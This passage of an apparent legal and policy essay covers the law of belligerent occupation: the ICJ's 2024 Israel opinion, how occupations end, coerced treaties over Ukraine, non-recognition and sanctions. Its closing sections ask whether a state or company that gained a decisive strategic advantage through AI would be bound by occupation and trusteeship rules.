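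In its second report to the Council, in November, the Board blamed both sides for failing to end hostilities (Cornwell, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*, 2026). It also complained that Israel restricted supplies and still refused to let the Palestinian committee begin work in Gaza (ETV Bharat, *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza, Warning Of Ceasefire Collapse*, 2026). The reporting duty has therefore produced public criticism of Israel, a Board member. It is less useful as a check on the Board itself, because the Board writes the reports.

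Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy for Gaza, told the Council on 30 November that the plan had brought real gains, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. All the hostages were home, major military operations had been scaled back and more aid was arriving. But Israeli strikes continued daily, civilians were still dying, and Hamas had not stopped its military activity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mladenov Presses Netanyahu to Honor Gaza Commitments* (2026) cited an Israeli official and two other sources who said Mladenov had warned Israel that the Board might have to give up its mandate.

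Israel had approved the stabilisation force the day before Mladenov spoke. The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) reported that several hundred Moroccan soldiers were to deploy first in the ruins of Rafah, but that the decision did not allow the Palestinian committee or a new police force to enter. In early December the Board was still asking Israel to let police recruits travel to Egypt for training and return to Gaza.

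## How occupations end and what makes occupiers comply

The law treats every occupation as temporary but sets no deadline for ending it. Arai-Takahashi concluded from the drafting records that the governments that wrote the rules expected occupations to be temporary. Even the 1949 delegates who wanted wider powers for occupiers did not seem to imagine an occupation lasting for decades. Several have since lasted that long, including Israel's occupation of the West Bank since 1967 and Turkey's of northern Cyprus since 1974. Without a legal deadline, other pressures have to make an occupier leave, or govern decently while it stays.

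### The one-year clause in Article 6

Article 6 of the Fourth Geneva Convention comes closest to setting a time limit on occupation, but it only limits how long some of the occupier's duties last. One year after the "general close of military operations", most of the Convention ceases to apply in occupied territory. An occupier that still governs must keep obeying certain listed articles, including Article 49, which bans deportation and settlement, and Article 59, which requires it to accept relief. The list omits Article 55, on food and medicine, and Article 56, on hospitals. Read literally, Article 6 would let Upland stop feeding Lowland's province a year after the fighting ended, though Upland would still have to admit food relief from abroad.

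The drafters of the Fourth Geneva Convention had Germany and Japan in mind and expected local authorities to resume governing within about a year. A Bulgarian delegate warned in 1949 that an occupation might last much longer, and wanted the whole Convention to apply until the occupation ended. Governments adopted that rule in 1977 in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol.

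In 2004 the International Court of Justice applied the one-year clause in Article 6 to the West Bank. It counted the year from the end of the operations that led to the occupation in 1967, so only the listed articles still bound Israel. Critics objected that Article 6 refers to a *general* close of operations, which comes later and is a stricter requirement. In 2024 the Court changed its approach and held that all of the occupier's obligations under the Convention stay in force if the local authorities have not resumed governing after a year.

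The ICRC reaches nearly the same result by different reasoning in its updated commentary on the Convention (2025). It argues that a general close of military operations will seldom come before an occupation ends, because an army generally has to maintain the occupation by military means.

The Court's reading gives better protection to people whose conqueror has no opponents left. The ICRC defines a general close as the point at which one can reasonably dismiss the likelihood of renewed hostilities. An occupier that nobody could resist might reach that point within weeks. But it would still be governing in place of the local authorities, so on the Court's reading it would keep every duty.

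### The 2024 ruling on Israel's presence

The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024) also addresses whether an occupier may stay at all. The Court held that the length of an occupation does not by itself change its status under occupation law. Whether the occupier's presence is legal depends on other rules, and the Court relied on two: the ban on acquiring territory by force and the right of peoples to self-determination.

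The Court said that conduct showing an intention to control occupied land permanently may indicate annexation. By 2023 about 465,000 settlers lived in some 300 settlements and outposts in the West Bank, and about 230,000 more lived in East Jerusalem. Israel had built infrastructure that tied the settlements to its own territory, and it applied its own law in full in East Jerusalem and extensively in the West Bank. The Court concluded that Israel meant these measures to last indefinitely and had annexed large parts of the territory. It added that security concerns could not override the ban on acquiring territory by force.

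The Court also found that Israel had violated the Palestinians' right to self-determination by breaking up the territory, absorbing parts of it and depriving them of its natural resources. An occupier may not attach conditions to that right, or leave a people in suspense indefinitely while it takes their land. These two breaches made Israel's presence unlawful throughout the territory, including Gaza, because the Court treated the territory as a single unit. Israel still had to obey occupation law until it left.

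The votes in the International Court of Justice's *ICJ’s Advisory Opinion* (2024) show where the judges disagreed:

| Finding | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's continued presence is unlawful | 11 | 4 |
| Israel must end it as rapidly as possible | 11 | 4 |
| Israel must stop new settlement and evacuate all settlers | 14 | 1 |
| Israel must make reparation | 14 | 1 |
| Other states must not recognise or assist the unlawful situation | 12 | 3 |

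Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu accepted that Israel had violated the ban on acquiring territory by force, but they thought the unlawful act was the annexation of Area C, the part of the West Bank under exclusive Israeli administration, not the occupation itself. They also thought that withdrawing completely without guarantees would expose Israel to serious security threats. Tomka nevertheless voted for the duty of non-recognition because he did not want other states to help Israel annex the land.

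Judges Nolte and Cleveland answered the legal objection by arguing that self-defence can justify holding territory for a time but never acquiring it, so an occupier loses that justification once its presence becomes a means of annexation. Their argument is persuasive for the West Bank. The majority's case is weaker for Gaza, where Israel had removed its settlements in 2005, because it depends on treating Gaza and the West Bank as one unit. The dissenters' concern about security bears more on when Israel should withdraw than on whether it must, and Judge Iwasawa pointed out that the Court had not required Israel to withdraw all its forces immediately and unconditionally.

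In September 2024 the General Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel leave the occupied Palestinian territory within twelve months (United Nations, *Diverging on How Best to Resolve Crisis*, 2024). Israel did not leave by the deadline. In July 2026 the UN's human rights office said that settler attacks and the creation of outposts had reached an all-time high (ARY News, *West Bank violence, annexation 'only getting worse'*, 2026).

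After the Court's 2025 opinion on relief, the Assembly passed another resolution, this one demanding full humanitarian access to Gaza. TRT World's *UNGA presses Israel to open Gaza to unhindered humanitarian relief* gives the vote as 139 to 12 and quotes the American envoy, who called the resolution a "performative text". The Assembly can show how isolated an occupier is, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and the United States can veto them.

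### Whether length alone makes an occupation unlawful

Twelve states told the Court that Israel's occupation had broken the law of occupation by lasting so long. Namibia and Kuwait, for example, argued that the law allows only temporary occupation and that Israel did not plan to end its presence. Judge Yusuf agreed, writing that 57 years of control had brought the occupation closer to colonial rule or conquest. Orna Ben-Naftali, Aeyal Gross and Keren Michaeli had made a similar case in a 2005 article, which influenced the test that Michael Lynk proposed to the UN in 2017.

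Chile, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States took the opposite view, that occupation is a fact and the law of occupation regulates what an occupier does without deciding whether it may be there. The drafting history supports them. Governments negotiated the 1977 Protocol when Israel's occupation was about ten years old, and they extended the protection of civilians to the end of an occupation without limiting how long an occupation could last. In 1949 the delegate from Monaco had complained that mentioning annexation in Article 47 might "throw doubt on the legality of the occupation". The conference kept the wording but did not make the occupier's presence unlawful.

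Arai-Takahashi thinks it paradoxical that rules written for a provisional situation now seem to allow an occupation of any length. The criticism is fair, but the rules only assume that an occupation will be short and don't prohibit a long one, and no court has found an occupation unlawful because of its duration alone. A fixed limit would also have drawbacks. If it were ten years, for example, an occupier could present its first nine as approved. Duration is more useful as evidence, because the longer an occupation lasts, the more an army has to explain if it claims to be defending its country.

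Pakistan, Algeria and several other states described the problem as an abuse of powers. Many national legal systems forbid officials to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied a similar idea in the Free Zones case, in which France had to keep certain districts near Geneva free of customs duties. France could police the boundary of those districts but could not use the police cordon as a disguised customs barrier. The jurist Charles De Visscher made the same distinction when he criticised Germany's use of Article 43 during the First World War. He wrote that an occupier abuses its powers when it pursues political ends under cover of administrative measures.

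Suppose Upland requisitions an orchard in Lowland's province for an army camp, pays the owner, and then builds houses there for families from Upland. The requisition order might look lawful under the Hague rules. On the abuse theory, Upland could no longer rely on its powers as an occupier under those rules, though it would keep its duties. It would have to justify the taking under other law, such as human rights law.

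One advantage of this theory is that nobody has to decide whether Upland was the aggressor. However, international courts have rarely decided a case on abuse of rights, and some lawyers doubt that the doctrine exists in international law. The doctrine also requires proof of the occupier's purpose, which is easy to provide once the houses are built, but by then the owner has lost the orchard.

Georges Abi-Saab and Marcelo Cohen would stop applying occupation law once an occupation is no longer temporary, leaving human rights law and self-determination to govern it. This could help an occupier annex the territory. For example, under occupation law the occupier tries residents in military courts, which human rights lawyers usually dislike. But if it used its own civilian courts instead, it would be extending its judicial system into the territory.

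### Lawful ways to end an occupation

Ferraro (2012) observes in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law* that the treaties do not set clear standards for when an occupation ends. An occupation generally ends when the occupier loses or gives up control, or when the lawful government freely agrees to the foreign presence.

An occupier can withdraw. Israel left southern Lebanon in May 2000, and UN surveyors marked a line to check that its troops had gone. An outside administration can also take over temporarily. In 1995 local Serb leaders and the Croatian government signed the Erdut Agreement on Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia that Serb forces had seized in 1991. The UN governed the region from 1996 and handed it to Croatia in January 1998. Andrea Logan, a US Navy lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), offers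 the agreement as one model for Ukraine. But the Serb leaders had good reason to sign, because Croatia had just retaken most of its other lost territory by force.

An occupying army can become an invited one if the local government consents to its presence and could have refused. Iraq's interim government invited the coalition to stay in 2004, but whether it could have refused was doubtful.

A peace treaty can settle both the withdrawal and the dispute that led to the war. Under their 1979 treaty, Israel returned the Sinai to Egypt in stages by April 1982, and Egypt accepted limits on the forces it could keep there. Those limits preserved much of the security that Israel had gained from holding the land. Both sides had something to bargain with, since Egypt's army had shown in 1973 that it could cross the Suez Canal, and the United States offered each side large amounts of aid.

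A ceasefire or armistice does not end an occupation, because the occupying army stays where it is. Article 36 of the Hague Regulations provides only that an armistice suspends military operations. Logan treats an armistice as a legal end to the conflict, but this is disputed.

### Ukraine and treaties obtained by force

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty only if unlawful force brought it about. If a peace treaty could still complete a conqueror's title to territory, as Vattel thought, an aggressor could get around the ban on conquest by bombing its victim until the victim signed.

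The Convention treats coercion more strictly than fraud or error. Under Article 45, a state that goes along with a treaty after learning of a fraud can lose the right to challenge it, but this rule does not apply to coercion. A Ukrainian government could therefore repudiate a forced cession many years after an earlier government signed it. Article 44 also prohibits keeping the harmless parts of a coerced treaty in force.

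At talks in Istanbul in June 2025, Russia demanded international recognition of its claims to Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions. It also demanded that Ukraine withdraw from the parts of those four that Ukraine still held. A 28-point American plan leaked in November 2025 offered Russia weaker recognition but still favoured it. The plan would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as "de facto" Russian, frozen the front line in the other two regions, and required Ukraine to give up the part of Donetsk it held.

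Logan argues in her Lieber Institute article that Ukraine could not validly cede territory under such pressure. She is right about formal cession, since Ukraine would be giving up the regions only because Russia had invaded. Ukraine's constitution requires a national referendum on any change to its territory, but a vote would not make the cession valid if the alternative was more bombing. The "de facto" formula would leave legal title with Ukraine, so Russia would remain an occupying power with all the duties of one. A promise to evacuate the rest of Donetsk would be as suspect as a cession, because Russia would gain more land through the threat of force.

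Taken literally, Article 52 could also void agreements that nearly everyone wants to keep. Ukraine, for example, would sign a ceasefire or a prisoner exchange only because Russia had attacked it. A more sensible reading would void a treaty only if it gives the aggressor something it had no right to. Under that reading, a ceasefire that leaves all territorial claims open would be valid. Since a coerced treaty is void as a whole, including any parts that would otherwise be valid, negotiators would be wise to put a ceasefire in a separate document from any territorial terms.

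Logan concedes that the talks may stall if Russia insists on recognition and is refused it. Article 52 denies Russia title to the territory but does not change who controls it, and an occupier that cares only about control may not mind.

### Fear of retaliation and the authority of courts

States sometimes obey the laws of war because the enemy could mistreat their own people in return. This reciprocity requires each side to hold something the other wants. During its advance into Kursk in 2024, Ukraine captured hundreds of Russian soldiers, many of them conscripts, and within weeks it had exchanged 115 conscripts for the same number of Ukrainian prisoners. In February 2025 President Zelensky offered to swap the land Ukraine held in Kursk for occupied Ukrainian territory. Russia refused, and Ukraine soon lost most of the land it had offered to trade.

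Occupied people are badly placed to benefit from reciprocity because their own army does not hold the enemy's towns. The American political scientist James Morrow compared compliance with different parts of the laws of war in the twentieth century and found that compliance was especially poor on the treatment of civilians. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids reprisals against protected civilians, so a state that obeys the law cannot answer abuses in kind. Fear of retaliation can restrain an occupier only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched or the occupied side may one day become the occupier.

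Domestic courts can restrain an occupier that is much stronger than the people it governs. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court ordered the army to reroute about 30 kilometres of the planned barrier north-west of Jerusalem because the harm to Palestinian villagers was out of proportion to the gain in security. The army complied, though Palestinians could not have forced it to. Courts can do this only if the government obeys them and the judges are willing to rule. The same court has declined to rule on the legality of Israel's settlement policy as a whole because it regards the question as political.

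Whether an occupier complies with an international court's ruling depends on what it wants from other states. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to compensate Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who could not reach her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey refused for five years, then paid in 2003, when it was trying to open membership talks with the European Union. In 2014 the same court awarded Cyprus €90 million for other violations. By then the membership talks had stalled, and more than a decade later Turkey had still not paid.

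The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August, but Mongolia, also a member of the court, received him in September 2024 and did not arrest him. The warrant has restricted his travel only slightly, because he can choose to visit countries that will not arrest him.

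### Refusing to recognise a conquest

States can also refuse to treat a conquest as lawful. The United States and others never recognised the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. When the three countries broke away in 1991, most governments treated them as existing states that had recovered their independence. This is the best result of non-recognition, but it took half a century and depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union.

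Three other cases were still unresolved in late 2025:

| Territory | How control began | Who accepts the claim | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Cyprus | Turkey invaded in 1974; Turkish Cypriots declared a state in 1983 | Turkey alone | Turkish troops remained, and the island was still divided |
| Western Sahara | Morocco moved in from 1975 as Spain left | The United States since 2020, Israel since 2023, and several African and Arab states | Morocco held about four-fifths of the territory |
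| Golan Heights | Israel captured it from Syria in 1967 and extended its law there in 1981 | The United States since 2019 | Israel held it, along with the UN buffer zone that it entered in December 2024 |

Governments have been most consistent about *Northern Cyprus*. The Security Council declared the new state legally invalid in 1983. Flights there have to go through Turkey, and in 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states could not accept export certificates from the northern authorities, which damaged the citrus trade with Britain. The north depends on Turkish money. These hardships have fallen mainly on Turkish Cypriots and did not make Turkey leave. They may have made a settlement more attractive, since about 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted for a UN reunification plan in 2004. Greek Cypriots, who were about to join the European Union whatever the result, rejected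 it by about 76 per cent.

Support for non-recognition can weaken, as it has over Western Sahara. Morocco denies that it is an occupier, but Arai-Takahashi lists the territory among long occupations. The International Court of Justice found in 1975 that Morocco had no ties of sovereignty there. No major power accepted Morocco's claim until December 2020, when President Trump recognised it as part of a deal in which Morocco restored relations with Israel. Spain, France and Britain later backed Morocco's plan to give the territory autonomy under Moroccan rule. In October 2025 the Security Council called for negotiations based on that plan.

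The European Court of Justice resisted this trend. In October 2024 it struck down the European Union's approval of trade and fishing agreements with Morocco because the people of Western Sahara had not consented to them. Within a year the Union negotiated a revised trade arrangement with Morocco.

The Security Council unanimously declared Israel's 1981 law on the Golan Heights void. The United States voted for that resolution but recognised Israel's sovereignty over the territory in 2019. By late 2025 no other state had done so, but Syria was too weak to recover the land, and its civil war had left it with little influence.

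Non-recognition has not returned the territory in any of these cases. It has preserved the legal claims, and it makes trade and property there less secure. States that withhold recognition can put pressure on an occupier only if they stay united and control something it values. This is hardest when the occupier or its ally is strong enough to offer each of them a separate bargain, as Morocco's ally, the United States, did in 2020.

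### Sanctions and armed resistance

Sanctions have worked quickly when the occupier depended on a stronger state. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt to take control of the Suez Canal and the Sinai. The United States refused to support the falling pound and blocked Britain from getting help from the International Monetary Fund. British and French troops left Egypt by Christmas, and Israel left the Sinai the following March, after President Eisenhower threatened it with sanctions too.

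Russia has been much harder to pressure into withdrawing. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves after the 2022 invasion and restricted much of its trade, but Russia sold its oil to China and India instead and kept its army in Ukraine. Sanctions can make an occupier comply only if it cannot replace what it loses. They would put little pressure on a state richer and more advanced than all the others, even though that state could impose sanctions itself.

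Armed resistance can succeed against a stronger army if the occupier's public will not accept the losses. In southern Lebanon, Hezbollah and other groups killed about two dozen Israeli soldiers a year in the 1990s. These losses did not threaten the Israeli army, but they turned many voters against the occupation, and Ehud Barak won the 1999 election after promising to withdraw. Hezbollah also had weapons from Iran and a supply route through Syria.

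The resistance in East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, needed outside pressure to win. Guerrillas kept the cause alive for 24 years but did not drive the Indonesian army out. Indonesia allowed a vote on the territory's future only after the Asian financial crisis had left it dependent on foreign lenders and its long-time ruler, Suharto, had fallen. In August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters chose independence. When militias backed by the army then burned much of the territory, American threats to cut off aid and loans helped persuade Indonesia to admit an Australian-led force.

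### Whether conquest pays

An occupier might leave without any of these pressures if ruling a hostile population cost more than it brought in. Many economists and political scientists have argued that conquering a modern economy is bound to be a bad investment, because workers resist and trade collapses. Peter Liberman tested this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) on cases including Nazi-occupied western Europe, the Japanese empire, Soviet control of eastern Europe and the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–25.

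He found that a ruthless conqueror could extract wealth from a modern society. Germany took about a third of France's national income during the occupation, with relatively few troops. Industrial societies produce more wealth to take, and their people depend on wages, railways and ration cards that an occupier can control. Most residents kept working because resistance was dangerous and no single person's refusal would have freed the country. In the Ruhr, German workers and officials refused to cooperate for most of 1923, but their government could not afford to keep paying them and called off the campaign. France then received coal until financial pressure from Britain and the United States helped push it into a settlement.

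Soviet control of eastern Europe was profitable at first, when Moscow took factories and goods as reparations, but became a burden as the planned economies stagnated. Stephen Brooks has also argued that modern wealth is harder to seize than it was in 1940, because much of it depends on skilled people who can leave and on companies that spread production across many countries. This is a good objection for a centre of software or finance, but it applies less to oil, grain or a port. Liberman's main finding requires only that conquest sometimes pays, and that it pays best for the occupiers least willing to obey the law.

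Conquest has become much rarer. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimate that states conquered an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year between 1816 and 1928, and about 15,000 a year after 1948. They attribute much of the decline to the outlawing of war. The timing fits, but nuclear weapons, American alliances and the end of colonial expansion also came in those years, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

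Dan Altman's 2020 study of conquest found that attempts to take over whole states became very rare after 1945, but attempts to seize parts of them remained more common than earlier researchers had thought. Attackers increasingly chose small areas, often without inhabitants or a garrison, and hoped that the victim would not go to war over them. This pattern suggests that avoiding war and the burden of governing hostile people mattered to them at least as much as the rule against conquest. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an exception.

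The main burden of governing an occupied territory is supplying soldiers and police. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants where there is serious unrest. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so by that measure it needed 500,000, and the coalition had less than half as many troops. The need for personnel limits even a victor with no rival army to fear, but only while it needs large numbers of its own people to watch and police the population.

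## Whether an advantage won through AI would fall under these rules

AI could reduce an occupier's need for soldiers and police, since software can already watch cameras and read messages, and machines may one day patrol streets. A power far ahead of everyone else in AI might escape most of the pressures that have made past occupiers comply. The hope that the rules for victors would still limit it depends on five premises:

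1. A state or company gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI.
2. It uses the advantage to direct other countries.
3. This counts as belligerent occupation or a post-war settlement.
4. The rules for occupiers and victors suit this kind of rule.
5. Someone can hold the power to those rules.

The fifth premise concerns enforcement and matters only if the other four hold.

### What makes an advantage decisive

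The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The blogger pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Bostrom meant the ability to create a permanent world government with a single decision-maker and use it to "dictate the future". Bostrom distinguished having this ability from being willing to use it. pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it, but has a less demanding standard for victory, which requires only that the holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

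Recent policy papers mostly leave world government out of the definition of a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require only a lasting ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power". A state could still suffer serious losses in using such an advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes it from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would let a state get its way with negligible losses. A state with a merely decisive advantage might defeat China but lose a city.

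*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome that deterrence and leave every rival at the holder's mercy. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a state with subnuclear dominance could direct most of the world's countries and still face a few that could resist it.

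### Whether AI could produce one

The case that AI could produce a decisive advantage starts with AI systems that do AI research. Each generation would help to build the next, so a small lead could grow quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader could then use its systems to design weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues give as examples sensors that reveal where submarines are and missile defences that stop an enemy from striking back.

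A defender might not have time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an attacker could find weaknesses in such a fleet faster than the navy could correct them.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leader's military capability must improve very suddenly, since gradual progress would give others time to keep pace or intervene. The new systems must also undermine nuclear retaliation.

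The American political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to meet the second condition. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a warhead smuggled into a city.

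The attacker also needs to succeed almost completely. The analyst Sam Winter-Levy and his co-guest told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, for example, 30 would survive.

Fearon's argument against a strategic monopoly is persuasive, though less so if AI progresses too fast for the defender to respond. It also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. He expects AI to make armies better at taking territory from countries that have no nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy says that nuclear deterrence does not rule out coercion. Subnuclear dominance is therefore more plausible than a strategic monopoly.

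It may be hard to tell when a state has gained either kind of advantage. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there is unlikely to be an equivalent way to detect the first superintelligent system. A government might learn only in a crisis that another state could overpower it, whereas residents usually know when a foreign army has taken their town.

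### The size of leads in 2026

AI companies' leads over one another have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

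The gap between the United States and China is wider. Every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models.

Other measures suggest a closer race. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that after a September launch, DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But models with similar scores on a general test can differ greatly in skills that matter in war. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American assessment of hacking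 ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on another index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on copying American models.

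These figures do not show that anyone has a decisive advantage. They compare AI models, not military strength, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. A lead of seven to nine months is long enough for Aschenbrenner's argument only if AI progress becomes much faster. There is also no agreed threshold for a sufficient lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

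### Whether the winner would direct other countries

A state could hold a decisive advantage and leave other countries alone. pimpale compares such a state to the United States in the early Cold War, when it could deliver atomic bombs and the Soviet Union could not yet respond in kind. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower objected that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The Soviet Union kept control of eastern Europe throughout this period.

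This is limited evidence of restraint, because a war would also have exposed western Europe to the Soviet army. A country leading in AI might be able to win with much smaller losses. It could still have reasons to hold back. Delaney suggests that a confrontation with China would divert resources from economic growth and give up gains from trade.

But even a winner with no wish to rule others would have a strong reason to interfere with their AI development, because its lead would last only until someone caught up. pimpale's definition of the advantage includes the power to stop rivals. To use that power, the winner would have to monitor chips, data centres and some research in every country that could build advanced AI. The second premise is therefore likely to hold at least for AI policy, and controlling AI policy could mean controlling much of a modern economy.

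### Four ways to rule with AI

Most proposals about AI dominance aim to prevent it or make it less threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, while Katzke and Futerman want a verified agreement not to race. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. The conclusions below about occupation and trusteeship are inferred from existing rules. These writers have not taken those positions, and no court has ruled on such a case.

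Suppose Upland uses AI-guided drones and cyberattacks to defeat Lowland in a week, and then sends troops to hold the capital. The law of occupation applies because it depends on who has authority in the territory, not how they won the war. Upland has all of an occupier's duties and gains no title to the land. Just-war theory also applies, so what Upland may demand depends on which side was the aggressor.

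Upland might send machines instead of troops. Armed drones circling over Lowland's cities would be much like an air force, which most of the ICRC's experts thought could not occupy a country by itself. But robots that ran checkpoints, arrested people and closed ministries would be doing an occupying army's work. Exempting them would defeat the purpose of the law, since residents would be as subject to Upland's authority as they would be under troops. The rules would still apply, but Upland would have less reason to leave. Soldiers' deaths helped end Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon, but the loss of robots would probably not have the same effect.

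Now suppose that no army crosses the border. Upland shuts down Lowland's power grid for an hour to show that it can, and threatens to destroy the grid. Lowland agrees to dismantle its data centres and follow Upland's foreign policy. Like American pressure on Venezuela after January 2026, this is not an occupation, because no foreign force is there to replace the local government.

Other rules would make Upland's conduct unlawful. The UN Charter bans threats of force, and many governments would treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it caused as much damage as bombing. Lowland's agreement would therefore be void, but Upland would not owe Lowland's people an occupier's duties.

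*Jus post bellum* also fits poorly, because there has been no war to settle. Lowland has done nothing wrong either, so on Orend's reasoning Upland would have no right to impose any terms.

Upland might not even need to threaten Lowland. Suppose Lowland runs its hospitals, tax office and police on AI systems that Upland hosts and can change or withdraw. Lowland signed the contracts freely because the systems were good and cheap. Years later, its ministers cannot refuse Upland anything important, because replacing the systems would take too long.

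The contracts would probably be valid, and the rule against intervention would apply only if Upland used Lowland's dependence to coerce it. Without foreign forces in Lowland, Article 42 would not apply. The closest precedent is in the International Court of Justice's opinions on Gaza, which match an occupier's duties to the control it still has. By analogy, a state that could direct Lowland's police through software might owe residents an occupier's policing duties. But Israel had once held Gaza with troops, so a court would have to extend the idea considerably to cover Upland, which would never have held Lowland.

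The theory of occupation by proxy would not help much either. Upland might meet the overall control test if its systems planned Lowland's military operations, but so might any country that sold planning software to an ally.

Trusteeship covers this kind of dependence better than occupation law does. Criddle and Fox-Decent base a state's duties on its power over people, so it should not matter whether that power comes from soldiers or software. Under their theory, for example, Upland could not switch off Lowland's hospital systems to win a trade dispute. However, governments have not accepted the theory as a general rule of international law.

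Finally, the advantage might belong to a company, since companies build the most advanced AI systems. The Hague and Geneva rules on occupation bind states, so a company that took control of Lowland for itself would not be an occupying power under them. Companies have ruled territory before. The East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and went on to govern much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. But it had a royal charter, and Parliament could regulate it.

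The line between a company and its government may also be unclear. Patell and Guest point out that the US government already buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and may become more closely involved with such companies. Rivals may assume the two are linked anyway. After Google DeepMind built a superhuman Go-playing system, for instance, Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as part of American power. If Upland's government directed the company's operations, Upland would be responsible for them. Upland could also be an occupier if the company's machines held territory on its behalf.

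If the company acted alone, the main legal remedy would be for Upland to control it through domestic law. That is realistic if the company is only weeks ahead of its competitors, but a company with a decisive advantage could overpower its own government too. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled AI that advanced would gain unprecedented power at home. The company's leaders could still be guilty of crimes under international law, but a court would need someone able to arrest them.

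The third premise is therefore true when an army, or machines doing an army's work, takes control of territory for a state. It is false or doubtful in the other cases, which may be the easier ways to use an AI advantage.

### Old laws in a new economy

Even where occupation law applies, some of its rules may be unsuitable. The conservationist principle works best if the old laws will still make sense when the sovereign returns, but AI could change an economy within a few years.

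The coastal province, for example, raises $300 million a year in local taxes. If two-thirds of that comes from taxes on wages and automation halves the wage bill, the province loses $100 million a year. The existing tax rules might not cover the output of machines, and the residents' needs could justify a new tax. Similar arguments could justify laws on who is liable for an AI system's mistakes or who owns what it produces. Each law might be reasonable, but together they could remake the economy without the residents' consent, as critics said the coalition's decrees did in Iraq. One solution is to have such laws expire when the occupation ends unless an elected local government renews them.

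The property rules also have a gap. If lawyers extended the usufruct rule to public data, Upland could copy decades of medical records to train its own AI, because copying leaves the originals intact. Lowland would lose the chance to sell access to the records or develop its own products first. The occupier's duty to govern for the population's benefit is a better basis for objecting, and it would require Upland to share what it gained.

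### Returning the means to compete

An occupier is supposed to hand territory back, and in Lowland's case this would include data centres and research laboratories. Returning them would restore Lowland's ability to build a rival AI, which the winner would have a strong reason to prevent.

Past victors had similar worries about weapons. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 and banned it from having an air force, tanks or submarines. Germany secretly developed aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union and rearmed openly in the 1930s.

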